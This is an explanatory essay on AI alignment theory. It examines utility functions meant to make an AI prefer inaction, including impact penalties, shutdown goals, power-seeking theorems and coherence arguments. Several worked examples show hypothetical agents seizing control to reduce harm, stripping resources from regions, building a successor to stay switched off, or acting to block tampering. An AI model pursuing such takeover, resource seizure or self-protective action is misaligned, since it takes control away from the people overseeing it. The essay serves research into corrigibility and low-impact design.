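# Utility functions built to make an AI prefer inaction: zero utility for harm, a small penalty for impact

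## Why "do nothing" is hard to write as a goal

A non-interventionist objective is a goal under which a capable AI system prefers doing nothing to changing the world. AI safety researchers have a practical reason to want one, because an off switch is of little use on a machine whose goals give it a reason to keep running or to leave other programs running in its place. Such a goal would also be of theoretical interest, because many in the field argue that almost any goal would lead a powerful agent to gather resources and influence, and a goal that reliably produced inaction would be an exception.

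One candidate sorts outcomes into two classes. Outcomes that the designer has classed as containing harm are harm states. They form a set, H, and they all score zero. Every other outcome scores 1, minus a small penalty for how far the agent has changed the world:

U = 0 for outcomes in H

U = 1 − εI for all other outcomes

Here *I* stands for impact, measured as the amount of change relative to a baseline, usually the world in which the agent does nothing. The penalty weight, ε, is the utility lost per unit of impact. This harm-and-impact function seems to directly express "leave the world alone, and above all do no harm", but whether it does depends on what a utility function can express.

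### Scores, choices and the null action

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Theorists use this model because departures from it tend to be self-defeating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an example in a 2016 lecture, abridged in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for rides around the same three cities. An agent without such faults behaves as if it had a utility function, regardless of how it works internally.

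Suppose an AI controls the valve on a half-full water tank. A full tank has utility 1, a half-full tank 0.6 and a flood 0. Opening the valve fills the tank with probability 80% and causes a flood with probability 20%, so its expected utility is 0.8. The null action, which stands for doing nothing, is to send the valve no signal. It leaves the tank half full, for a certain utility of 0.6. Since 0.8 is higher, the AI opens the valve. If the chance of a flood were 50%, opening the valve would have an expected utility of only 0.5, and the AI would do nothing. The calculation treats the null action like any other, so the AI chooses it only when it has the highest expected utility.

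The zero point and scale of the utilities are also arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility in the example gives the two actions expected utilities of 10.8 and 10.6, and multiplying every utility by 100 gives them 80 and 60. The AI opens the valve in both cases. In general, if V = aU + b and a is positive, an action's expected V is a times its expected U, plus b, so V and U rank the actions in the same order. Subtracting 1 from every utility gives the flood a utility of −1 and the full tank, which is the best outcome, a utility of zero.

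So a score of zero has no meaning of its own, such as neutrality or rest. The harm-and-impact function could assign −1 to harm states and −εI to everything else, and the agent would make exactly the same choices. Those choices depend on the size of the gap between harm and harmlessness relative to the impact penalty. Changing ε alone, or raising the score of harm states alone, is not a rescaling and can change what the agent does.

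"Outcome" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a snapshot of the world at one time or a history, which is the whole sequence of world states and agent actions. In *The Friendly AI Game*, an early forum thread where people proposed goals for an AI and others worked out how those goals would go wrong, one commenter explained that decision theory normally gives each possible future a single value. A designer can instead score each moment and add up the scores, though the sum may be infinite.

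For a goal of inaction, it matters a good deal whether the utility function scores snapshots of the world or whole histories. Rivers shift and people age without any help from an AI, so an agent that gave its top score to the world as it looks today would have to prevent these changes. Scoring only the final snapshot has a different problem: an agent that strips a forest for fuel and regrows it in time scores as well as one that never touched it. Whether the agent did nothing is a fact about the history, and a snapshot may not show it. Some later work on shutdown uses histories from the start. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

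### Why an indifferent agent does not leave people alone

An AI may still have reason to interfere with people even if its utility function leaves them out. *The Friendly AI Game* began with a proposal of this kind, for an AI that cares only about a small geographical area. The opening post also reported the objection that this AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

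Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed that objection mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among the regions. These resources can include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of separate utilities for the regions, and it depends only on their final states, so it is a snapshot function. The agent picks the best plan that its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if that region contributes the same utility whatever its final state.

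The central notion is a "cheap lunch": a plan within one region that gives back whatever resources the agent put in and at some point yields more. Their illustration is solar panels, which take energy to build and later repay it. (They also use the term "null action", but for any action that yields no new resources. An agent could level a town for no gain and still count as taking null actions there.)

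Three theorems follow from these definitions. Suppose a cheap lunch exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and the agent's best plan leaves enough spare resources to start it. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. Leaving the region alone may be equally good, but if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal plan takes them. The proof is that the region adds the same constant to the agent's utility whatever happens there, so any gain elsewhere is an overall gain.

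The result is the same if the agent cares a little about the region. Suppose the region's best and worst states differ by Δu in the agent's utility. If the agent can gain more than Δu by using the region's resources elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes them. For example, an agent that could gain 8 units of utility from the resources, and would lose at most 5 by ruining the region, will ruin it unless a gentler plan does as well.

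Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If region h, where the humans live, has weight zero and the other regions contain at least m zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits in h, or all but one.

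Giving h a positive weight does not protect it either. The agent then burns the bits in h or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. This case matters more for the question of inaction because the agent cares about the region and still rearranges nearly everything there. Its utility function rewards 1s and puts no value on the region staying as it was.

The theorems allow several exceptions, one of which is that some resources may not be worth extracting. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, the agent takes resources if their usefulness outweighs what it takes to extract them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would spare the Earth. They put sunlight at around 10⁷ joules per square metre of land per day, with roughly another 10⁸ joules per square metre stored in living matter. Richer resources in space would not protect the Earth, since an agent can harvest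 both, as *But why would the AI kill us?* also points out. Trade would protect people only while the agent gained more from trading than from taking.

A designer could also give the agent a utility function that values the state of the region enough to outweigh anything the agent could do with the region's contents. Another option is to build a system that does not maximise at all, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call limited optimisation.

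The harm-and-impact function is meant to exploit another gap. The agent is bound to take resources only if it has some use for them. If doing nothing already earned the highest possible score, extra resources could not improve it. Taking them could at most tie with doing nothing, and even a tiny penalty for impact would break the tie in favour of leaving the region alone.

But in the regional model every action has a known result, while real agents face uncertainty, which can give an agent a reason to keep acting even when the top score is easy to reach. Yudkowsky's MIRI lecture describes a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot can always make it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full, so it always has a use for more water and machinery.

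A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a plain-language guide to the theorems about the regional model, objected to calling the instrumental convergence hypothesis proven. One can prove things about a toy model, but someone still has to show that the result holds when the model changes and that the model resembles reality. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede some of this, acknowledging that their agent maximises perfectly and stands outside the universe it acts on. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the wider claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

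The philosopher David Thorstad is less impressed by the theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he remarks that nobody should be surprised when an agent that cares nothing for humanity treats it badly. He adds that designers choose the weights, so they could give the human region a large one, and the agent would then move resources into it from elsewhere. This is a strong reply to the claim that powerful agents will disempower humanity. It doesn't help someone who wants an agent that stays out of the way, because in the Bit Universe the agent works especially hard on a heavily weighted region. The theorems are best read as showing only that leaving people out of the utility function does not keep the agent away from them.

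### The missing "do nothing" function

Yudkowsky encountered this problem when he tried to design a suspend button for the cauldron robot. He wanted pressing the button to change the robot's goal, and the obvious new goal was to do nothing. But, he told his audience, "we don't have a utility function that says, 'Do nothing.'" For the rest of the argument he used a stand-in function, worth 1 if the robot suspends itself safely to disk and shuts down all its continuing operations, and 0 otherwise. This leaves most of the problem unsolved, because "safely" has no definition and nobody has specified which of the robot's effects on the world count as continuing operations.

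In 2020 a user of the forum LessWrong quoted the remark in *do nothing utility function 3 years later* and asked what had changed. The user saw some pointers in Attainable Utility Preservation, a method that penalises an agent for altering its ability to achieve other goals, but worried that an instruction to maximise attainable utility would make the agent seek resources again. Someone replied with proposals that might lead to agents that let people change their utility functions, and said that most of the work they had seen consisted of thought experiments with some mathematics. This is progress on a related problem, but it does not provide a utility function that makes an AI do nothing.

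*Shutdown utility function*, a page on the wiki-style AI alignment site Arbital, describes the problem of finding a utility function that makes an agent switch itself off harmlessly and do nothing else. The simplest candidate gives every outcome the same utility. It fails because every action, including doing nothing, then has the same expected utility, so maximising doesn't favour any of them. The machine's behaviour then depends on whatever its internal processes happen to be doing already, and according to Arbital, that behaviour could be both coherent and harmful.

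This is the same tie as in the regional model, but it now covers the whole universe. A participant in *The Friendly AI Game* proposed something similar, an AI that gets all its utility from having been created and is biased towards action when options are equal. Another participant replied that such a machine would do random things. A designer could instead have the machine choose the null action in every tie. The restraint would then come from the tie-breaking rule, and it would disappear if the utility function favoured any other action even slightly.

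The opposite difficulty is that a rock or an unplugged computer already does nothing, harmlessly. Someone in the same thread suggested that an AI could maximise its utility by staying inert, like "an extremely expensive sentient rock", and wondered whether that should count as a win. Arbital excludes the rock by requiring the utility function to produce "switch yourself off and do nothing else" in a generally intelligent agent that would make paperclips if it had a paperclip-making goal instead. A rock given that goal would make no paperclips, so its stillness isn't caused by a utility function. Arbital also requires the agent to shut down safely even if it could bring about any outcome with a single action.

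That last requirement is hard to meet because an agent can pursue "being off" as actively as any other goal. There is always some small chance that someone will switch it back on. In Arbital's example, an agent about to shut down first builds a second agent to absorb all the matter in the universe and use it to keep the first one off forever. A commenter on the entry suggests rewarding any probability of shutdown above 99.999%, which would remove the incentive to push the probability even higher, but notes that the AI might copy itself to get around the rule.

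Opinion is divided on how hard the specification is. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that shutdown is easier to define than the plausible alternatives, and that an AI with this goal and access to its own off-button would simply press it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints parts of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses "shut down with a minimum of further side effects" as an example of a goal and calls the ability to specify it unrealistic. The two texts disagree less than they appear to, because they describe different goals. The second goal covers the machine's effects on the rest of the world as well as whether it is off, and those effects are harder to specify.

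### Where the harm-and-impact function comes from

The harm-and-impact function is intended to supply that harder half by scoring the world rather than the machine. It has no known inventor and combines ideas from different authors. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the problem it is meant to solve but do not state the function.

The most similar function is in Yudkowsky's lecture. To stop the robot from flooding the workshop, he considered a function worth 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact if it is empty. For one version of the impact term, he proposed a comparison with a privileged "do nothing" action. Like the harm-and-impact function, his has two cases and a deduction for impact. But his cases separate success at a task from failure, so the robot still has a job to do, and the deduction applies to both. The harm-and-impact function uses harm to separate its cases instead.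 It gives no reward for completing a task, and it deducts nothing for impact when an outcome falls in H.

*The mathematics of reduced impact*, an early forum request for help with the formal details, proposed measuring an AI's impact by comparing the actual world with one in which the AI never existed. On this view, an AI has little impact if its absence would have made little difference.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) replaces ordinary utility with a harm-penalised version, in which a parameter λ controls how much expected utility the agent will give up to reduce expected harm. At λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to harm, and it becomes more averse as λ rises. A small injury carries a smaller penalty than a large one in this scheme, whereas the harm-and-impact function gives a bruise and a massacre the same score of zero if the designer has put both in H.

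## The constructed function and the choices it produces

The harm-and-impact function gives 0 to outcomes in H and 1 − εI to all others. Whether an agent with this function stays idle depends on what else it could do and on how likely each option is to end in harm.

Let H contain every outcome in which harm occurs, whoever or whatever causes it. Let impact run from 0, for no change from the baseline, to 1, for the largest change the measure can register.

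### When doing nothing wins

Outcomes in H add nothing to an action's expected utility. Every other outcome adds its probability multiplied by 1 − εI. The total for an action a is

EU(a) = 1 − P(H | a) − εJ(a)

Here P(H | a) is the probability of harm if the agent takes action a, and J(a) is the expected impact of a, counting only harmless outcomes. If an action has a 10% chance of ending in harm and an impact of 0.5 otherwise, then J(a) is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

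The null action has no impact, because it is the baseline, so its expected utility is simply 1 − P(H | null). It does at least as well as action a when 1 − P(H | null) is at least 1 − P(H | a) − εJ(a). Rearranging gives the condition for inaction:

P(H | null) − P(H | a) ≤ εJ(a)

The left side is how much the action lowers the probability of harm, and the right side is the penalty for the action's impact. If the two sides are equal, the action ties with doing nothing. The agent stays idle only if the condition holds for every available action.

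An action that does not reduce the probability of harm is worse than inaction, however small ε is, because the left side is zero or negative and the penalty on the action's impact is positive. As intended, an agent with this function would not level a forest to make paperclips.

But the agent still has a use for resources. As long as some harm might occur without its help, doing nothing scores less than 1, and the agent can raise its score by making harm less likely. Money, information and control over other people's decisions could all help it do that. Despite the penalty, the agent will accept one unit of impact if this reduces the probability of harm by more than ε.

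### A takeover at a small penalty

Suppose an AI foresees a 5% chance of harm over the next year if it does nothing. It could send a mild warning to the people in charge, which would lower the chance to 4% and have an impact of 0.02. It could also seize control of everything that might go wrong, which would lower the chance to 0.1% and have the maximum impact of 1. The table uses these invented numbers to give the expected utility of each action at three penalty weights.

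| Action | Chance of harm | Impact | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 0 | 0.9500 | 0.9500 | 0.9500 |
| Mild warning | 4% | 0.02 | 0.9598 | 0.9588 | 0.9485 |
| Takeover | 0.1% | 1 | 0.9890 | 0.9391 | 0.3996 |

At ε = 0.01, the agent takes over, because the takeover lowers the probability of harm by 0.049 and its impact penalty is only about 0.01. At ε = 0.06, the takeover's penalty is about 0.06, so the agent prefers inaction to the takeover. It still gives the warning, which lowers the probability of harm by 0.01 and has a penalty of only about 0.001. The warning's J is 0.96 × 0.02, or 0.0192, so by the condition for inaction, the agent does nothing only when ε is above 0.01 / 0.0192, or about 0.52.

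The agent behaves most drastically when the impact penalty, ε, is small. As ε shrinks towards zero, the agent comes to put the probability of harm above all else and uses impact only to choose between equally safe actions. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study preferences with this strict order of priority, under which the slightest rise in the chance of an unsafe outcome outweighs any gain elsewhere. They show that no utility function with a single number per outcome can represent such preferences. The harm-and-impact function uses a single number per outcome, so it never reaches that extreme. At any fixed ε, a large enough impact can still outweigh a small enough reduction in the probability of harm.

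The weight needed for restraint also depends on how dangerous the world is, which the designer does not control. Keep ε at 0.06, but suppose the chance of harm without the agent is 20%. Doing nothing now scores 0.80. A warning that lowers the chance to 19% scores about 0.81, and a takeover that lowers it to 0.1% still scores 0.939. The agent therefore seizes control, though it would have sent a warning in a safer world. Roughly, a takeover that removes nearly all harm beats inaction whenever the background chance of harm is greater than ε.

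Minor interventions are harder to rule out than takeovers. For example, an email might lower the chance of harm from 5% to 4.9% with an impact of 0.0001. The penalty weight ε would have to exceed 10 to stop the agent from sending it, because the reduction in the chance of harm is ten times the impact. Many designers would be glad to have the email sent, but an AI that sends it does not have a strictly non-interventionist objective, and by the same calculation it would choose a takeover at a lower ε.

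### Counting only the harm that the agent causes

The results change if H contains only the outcomes in which the agent itself has caused harm. If we assume for now that standing by never counts as causing harm, the null action has no chance of ending in H and no impact, so it scores exactly 1. No outcome can score higher, and any action with some impact or some chance of causing harm scores lower.

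P(H | null) is now zero, so the left side of the condition for inaction can never be positive, and the agent does nothing at every positive value of ε. Suppose the warning in the example carries no risk of causing harm. At ε = 0.01 it scores 0.9998, which is still lower than the score for doing nothing. If the takeover has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, it scores 0.989, as before, but it no longer beats doing nothing because the calculation no longer counts the harm it would prevent.

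This version also avoids the problem with the cauldron robot, which could always make a full cauldron slightly more probable. Here the null action is certain to earn the top score, so the agent cannot make that score more probable by acting. However, the agent never does anything, even to warn of a fire it had no part in starting.

Shakerinava and colleagues liken their safety-first objectives to the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. If H contains all harm, the harm-and-impact function covers both prohibitions, and the second drives the agent to take over. The second no longer applies if H contains only harm that the agent causes. The agent's choice therefore depends largely on whether the designer can define "cause" so that an agent that does nothing never counts as causing harm.

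The margin in favour of inaction can also be very small. The warning scores only 0.0002 less than inaction, so a small reward for some other purpose, or a small error in the agent's estimate of impact, would be enough to reverse the choice.

### Four defects in the scoring

The 1 in the formula affects the agent's choices because it is added only to harmless outcomes. A constant added to every outcome would have no effect. Without the 1, harmless outcomes would score −εI while harm still scored zero. Perfect inaction would then score the same as any harmful outcome, and any harmless action with some impact would score less than either. At ε = 0.01, the mild warning would score about −0.0002, so the agent would choose a certain disaster over sending it.

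Machine learning researchers ran into a similar problem with programs that learn by imitation, in which a classifier rewards each step according to how closely it resembles an expert's behaviour. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that common methods implicitly gave a reward of zero to everything after an episode ended. As a result, a program learned to finish early if every step before the end earned a negative reward, and to keep going if every step earned a positive one.

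Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, for a total reward of about 0.77. A program that goes back to the first state and repeats the step before finishing collects about 1.06, so looping earns more reward. To remedy this, Kostrikov and colleagues also learned a value for the end state. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, later adapted the example into two tests, one where every reward is +1 and one where every reward is −1. An algorithm biased towards stopping early does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one.

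Restoring the base utility of 1 for harmless outcomes is not enough if impact has no upper limit. At ε = 0.01, a harmless outcome with an impact above 100 scores below zero, which is worse than harm. An agent that had harmlessly caused an impact of 150 would be heading for a score of −0.5. It could raise this to zero by injuring someone, because outcomes in H score zero whatever their impact.

An unlimited impact penalty can be reasonable in some designs. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) defines an AI's utility as its reward for a task minus a weighted impact penalty. It limits the reward but not the penalty, so no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. The function assigns no fixed score to a class of harmful outcomes, so the agent cannot escape the penalty by causing harm.

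In the harm-and-impact function, the designer can keep the utility of every harmless outcome above zero, the utility of harm, by capping impact at 1 and choosing an ε below 1. But once the agent reaches the cap, further disruption adds no penalty. The limit on ε also conflicts with the aim of complete inaction, since stopping the email in the earlier example requires an ε above 10.

Another defect is that the function scores all harm states alike. Suppose the agent must choose between an action that is certain to bruise someone and a gamble with an impact of 1 that has a 99% chance of causing a massacre and a 1% chance of causing no harm. The bruise scores zero. At ε = 0.01 the gamble scores 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, so the agent takes the gamble. Shakerinava and colleagues' model also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, which is reasonable if they are all catastrophes but much less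 so if they include bruises.

Because harm states carry no impact penalty, the penalty also restrains the agent less as harm becomes more likely. Suppose ε is 0.06 and an action with an impact of 1 lowers the probability of harm by 0.001. If the probability falls from 5% to 4.9%, the expected penalty is about 0.057, which exceeds the 0.001 gain from the lower risk, so the agent does not act. If the probability falls from 99% to 98.9%, the penalty applies only in the 1.1% of cases that turn out harmless. The expected penalty is then 0.00066, which is less than the gain, so the agent acts.

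If harm is certain whatever the agent does, every action scores zero, and the function no more guides the agent's choice than a constant utility function would. This situation need not be rare. If the function scores whole histories, and H contains every history with harm in it, then a single injury puts all possible futures in H. The agent then has no reason to avoid further harm or to limit its impact. The same applies if only harm caused by the agent counts, because after its first harmful accident, killing many people scores the same as doing nothing.

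### Adding a task

Few people want an AI that does nothing, so a designer might add a reward, u, for a useful task. Harmless outcomes then score 1 + u − εI. Harm still scores zero, and H again contains only harm that the agent causes.

The reward can make the agent willing to risk harm. Suppose a completed task is worth 0.5 and has an impact of 0.02, with ε at 0.01. If the task has a 10% chance of causing harm, its expected utility is about 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, compared with 1 for doing nothing. The agent would accept a risk of up to about 33%. Reducing the reward to 0.01 lowers that limit to about 1%. To keep the agent careful, the designer has to make the task worth very little compared with the absence of harm.

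The 1 is the same for all plans with no risk of causing harm, so it doesn't affect the choice among them. The agent then maximises u − εI, and its behaviour depends on how strong the penalty is. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), worked out what happens as the penalty weakens. His proofs divide impact by R instead of multiplying it by ε, so R is 1/ε and a weaker penalty means a larger R.

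If the penalty is strong enough, the agent chooses the plan with the highest utility among those with the least impact, which normally means doing nothing. A useless plan with an impact of 0.99 would then beat one with a utility of a billion and an impact of 1. If the penalty is weak enough, the agent chooses the plan with the highest utility overall. Between these extremes, each plan is optimal over a single unbroken range of penalty weights or not at all. As the penalty weakens, each switch is to a plan with both higher utility and higher impact.

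The switching points come from a simple comparison. Suppose plan b is more useful than plan a and has more impact. The agent prefers b when the extra utility is greater than ε times the extra impact, which means when

ε < (u(b) − u(a)) / (I(b) − I(a))

TurnTrout illustrates this with odd jobs, where money stands for utility and hours for impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden pays $15 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four hours. The penalty weight is the value the worker puts on an hour of free time. The worker does nothing while that value is above $20, and mowing becomes worthwhile once it falls below $20. The newspaper round averages $11.25 an hour, but it pays only $25 more than mowing for three more hours, so the worker switches to it only when an hour is worth less than about $8.33. The worker never chooses the garden, which pays less than the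 lawn for the same time.

The newspaper round looks worse once mowing is an option because the worker has already taken the best-paid hour. TurnTrout proves that once the agent has moved to a better plan, a more drastic one always offers less for each additional unit of impact than it did at the start.

These results also apply to the original harm-and-impact function, even though it assigns no task, because preventing harm in effect serves as one. In the formula for expected utility, the probability of avoiding harm takes the place of u, and J takes the place of I. In the worked example, the agent switches from inaction to the warning when ε falls to about 0.52. The takeover becomes better than inaction at about 0.049, but better than the warning only at about 0.040, because the warning already prevents some of the harm with little impact.

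### Turning down the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it may not be safe to start with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing and then weaken it gradually until the agent does something useful. A designer could lower the penalty's weight a million times with no effect, and the next reduction might take the agent straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour.

A modest plan may never be the best choice at any penalty weight ε. For example, an agent might have three options. Doing nothing has zero utility and zero impact, a modest plan has a utility of 0.3 and an impact of 1, and a drastic plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 2. As ε falls, the drastic plan becomes better than inaction at 0.5. The modest plan becomes better than inaction only at 0.3, when the drastic plan is already far better than both. If the agent instead had to choose the most useful plan with an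 impact of at most 1, it would choose the modest one.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen in a continuous problem. The task is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin(x) equals the limit. If a designer replaces the limit with a penalty of c × sin(x), no value of c gives this solution. Every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin(x) lower than necessary and makes cos(x) as large as it can be.

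Ramirez and colleagues conclude that designers should impose non-negotiable requirements directly. They add that a limit is easier to check than a penalty weight. Anyone can see when a designer relaxes a limit, but lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning.

TurnTrout considers hard limits but mostly prefers penalties, which tend to delay catastrophic plans for longer. In the three-plan example, suppose the drastic plan has an impact of 10 instead of 2. As the penalty weight ε falls, the modest plan becomes the best choice at 0.3, and the drastic plan overtakes it only at about 0.078. Across the wide range between those weights, the agent does something useful without doing anything terrible.

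He gives a condition that guarantees such a range when utility runs from 0 to 1. He divides the smallest impact of any catastrophe by the largest impact of any reasonable plan, leaving out plans that others beat at no extra impact. He then multiplies by the difference in utility between the best and worst reasonable plans. If catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and the utilities differ by 0.3, the result is at least 3. Once the penalty is weak enough to guarantee that a reasonable plan has appeared, the designer would have to make it at least three times weaker before any catastrophe could win. A refined version of the calculation raises the factor to 4.5 if the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4.

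The condition is useful because the designer does not need to list every plan the AI could think of. But it requires a trustworthy lower bound on the impact of catastrophes, and TurnTrout accepts that people would have to estimate the ratio informally. The guarantee is also relative, so it does not show that any particular starting value of R is safe. An R of 1 could already be high enough to allow a catastrophe. He suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it in steps of that size.

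A commenter on the post, Donald Hobson, objected that an AI might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Such a plan would probably involve taking over the universe, and no ordinary penalty would stop it, so Hobson preferred a hard limit. TurnTrout replied that utility in his setting cannot exceed 1. This answers the objection as stated, because any plan with a penalty greater than 1 then loses to doing nothing. The harm-and-impact function has the same protection, since the agent cannot lower the probability of harm by more than 1. In the worked example, though, the takeover's penalty at ε = 0.01 was far below 1.

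Early experiments showed both ends of the range. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested a penalty on simulated agents in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and the penalty depended on how much an action changed the agent's ability to earn other, randomly generated rewards.

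Reaching the goal ended the episode and made all the other rewards unattainable, which always counted as an impact of exactly 1. With a penalty weight of λ, finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and agents with a weight above 1 never finished. At small weights, agents in the crate world caused the side effect again. At intermediate weights, they could reach the goal and leave the crate retrievable. Turner and colleagues suggested that a designer could lower the weight until the agent became effective. A suitable weight was easy to identify in a grid world, where the experimenters knew in advance which side effect to look for. Overman and Bayati (2026) write in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method offers no principled way to choose a weight that meets a given safety target.

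Outside a grid world, the designer may not notice that the agent has left the safe range. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the AI may foresee long-term effects of its actions that people do not. They regard the choice of weight as an open problem even with a correct measure of impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein raise the possibility that no penalty weight would make the AI both helpful and unobtrusive. If people can tell that a powerful AI has done something, the news alone might influence economic policy or the future development of AI, and the AI might be able to predict this. Every useful action would then have a large impact.

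## What makes a utility function gerrymandered

A utility function is gerrymandered if its designer chose its categories to produce a particular behaviour and they do not follow any simple feature of the world. The harm-and-impact function is open to this criticism because its designer wanted restraint and chose the harm states and the impact penalty to get it. A designer who can choose any categories can write a utility function for any behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would call purposeful.

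### A utility function for every behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed how in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, meaning a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy dictates action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every time step, and any other behaviour earns less. Every policy therefore maximises its own policy-matching function. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list. None of them seems to have a goal, and nobody could exploit them with a series of trades.

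The construction works because it scores histories that include the agent's own actions. Under such a function, even the traveller who keeps paying for rides around the same three cities could be acting rationally, because the function scores the rides too.

The utility function for a policy of permanent inaction gives 1 for every step at which the agent takes the null action and 0 for every other step. An agent that maximizes the expected total may still act to protect its future inaction. Suppose the agent will run for 100 steps, and there is a 10% chance that someone will tamper with it after the first step and make it act at every later step. If it does nothing, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1, or 90.1. If it uses the first step to prevent the tampering and does nothing afterwards, it scores 99, so it chooses to act.

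A designer can close this gap by scoring the whole history at once, giving 1 if every action is null and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing then has an expected score of 0.9, and locking out the intruder scores 0. The rule also gives 0 to the agent in Arbital's example, which builds a second agent to keep itself switched off, because building something is an action. But after a single non-null action, the score is 0 whatever the agent does next, so it no longer has a reason to prefer inaction. The harm-and-impact function has the same problem after the first injury.

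### Scoring acts and scoring outcomes

The harm-and-impact function does not refer to a policy, and it refers to the agent's acts mainly through the baseline. The all-or-nothing function ranks a warning and a takeover as equally bad because both are actions. The harm-and-impact function distinguishes between them, and in the earlier example it ranked the takeover higher at one penalty weight and the warning higher at another.

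This utility function also rules out some behaviour, such as taking an action that has some impact and makes harm more likely. If an agent knowingly did this, an observer could conclude that it had a different utility function. No behaviour could count against policy-matching functions in general, because there is one for every policy.

This difference disappears if the designer can put anything into H. Suppose H contains every history in which the agent takes an action other than the null action. Doing nothing has no impact, so the agent scores 1 if it never acts and 0 otherwise, which makes the harm-and-impact function the same as the all-or-nothing function for permanent inaction. A designer could instead fill H with every history in which the robot fails to twitch on schedule. The robot would then twitch, as long as the impact penalty stayed below 1.

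The function is only as contrived as its set of harm states, H. If H contains all harm, its boundary follows a feature of the world that people already have a word for. If H contains only harm that the agent causes, its boundary depends partly on the agent's own acts, which is why this version produced inaction at every penalty weight.

### The argument from coherence

Contrived utility functions would matter little if capable agents had to have ordinary goals about the state of the world. A well-known argument that they must has three steps: capable agents avoid strategies that are losing by their own standards, agents that avoid such strategies maximise expected utility, and agents that maximise expected utility pursue goals in the world, which gives them reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

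Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a standard statement of the case for expected utility. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but argues that if people cannot catch a powerful machine defeating its own purposes, the machine must look coherent to them.

Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent would look like an expected utility maximiser, but denies that this implies anything about its goals, since the twitching robot looks like one too. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, illustrates the missing premise with a restaurant customer from Yudkowsky's essay, who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and back again. This wastes money if the customer cares about which pizza he ends up with. But if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is getting something he wants for his money.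 Calling the behaviour incoherent assumes that the customer's preferences are about future states.

Yudkowsky replies that training supplies this premise. Almost any environment in which an AI learns from rewards will base those rewards on later outcomes, so training would eliminate a preference for going round in circles, much as evolution did in animals. This is a good reason to expect ordinary training to produce goals, but it is a claim about how people train AI systems, and Shah had already set such claims aside in his post. He wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but argues that intelligence alone does not imply goals.

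In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a weaker link between coherence and goals, arguing that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Her argument applies to an agent's internal preferences as well as its visible behaviour. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 for what the $5 membership already provided.

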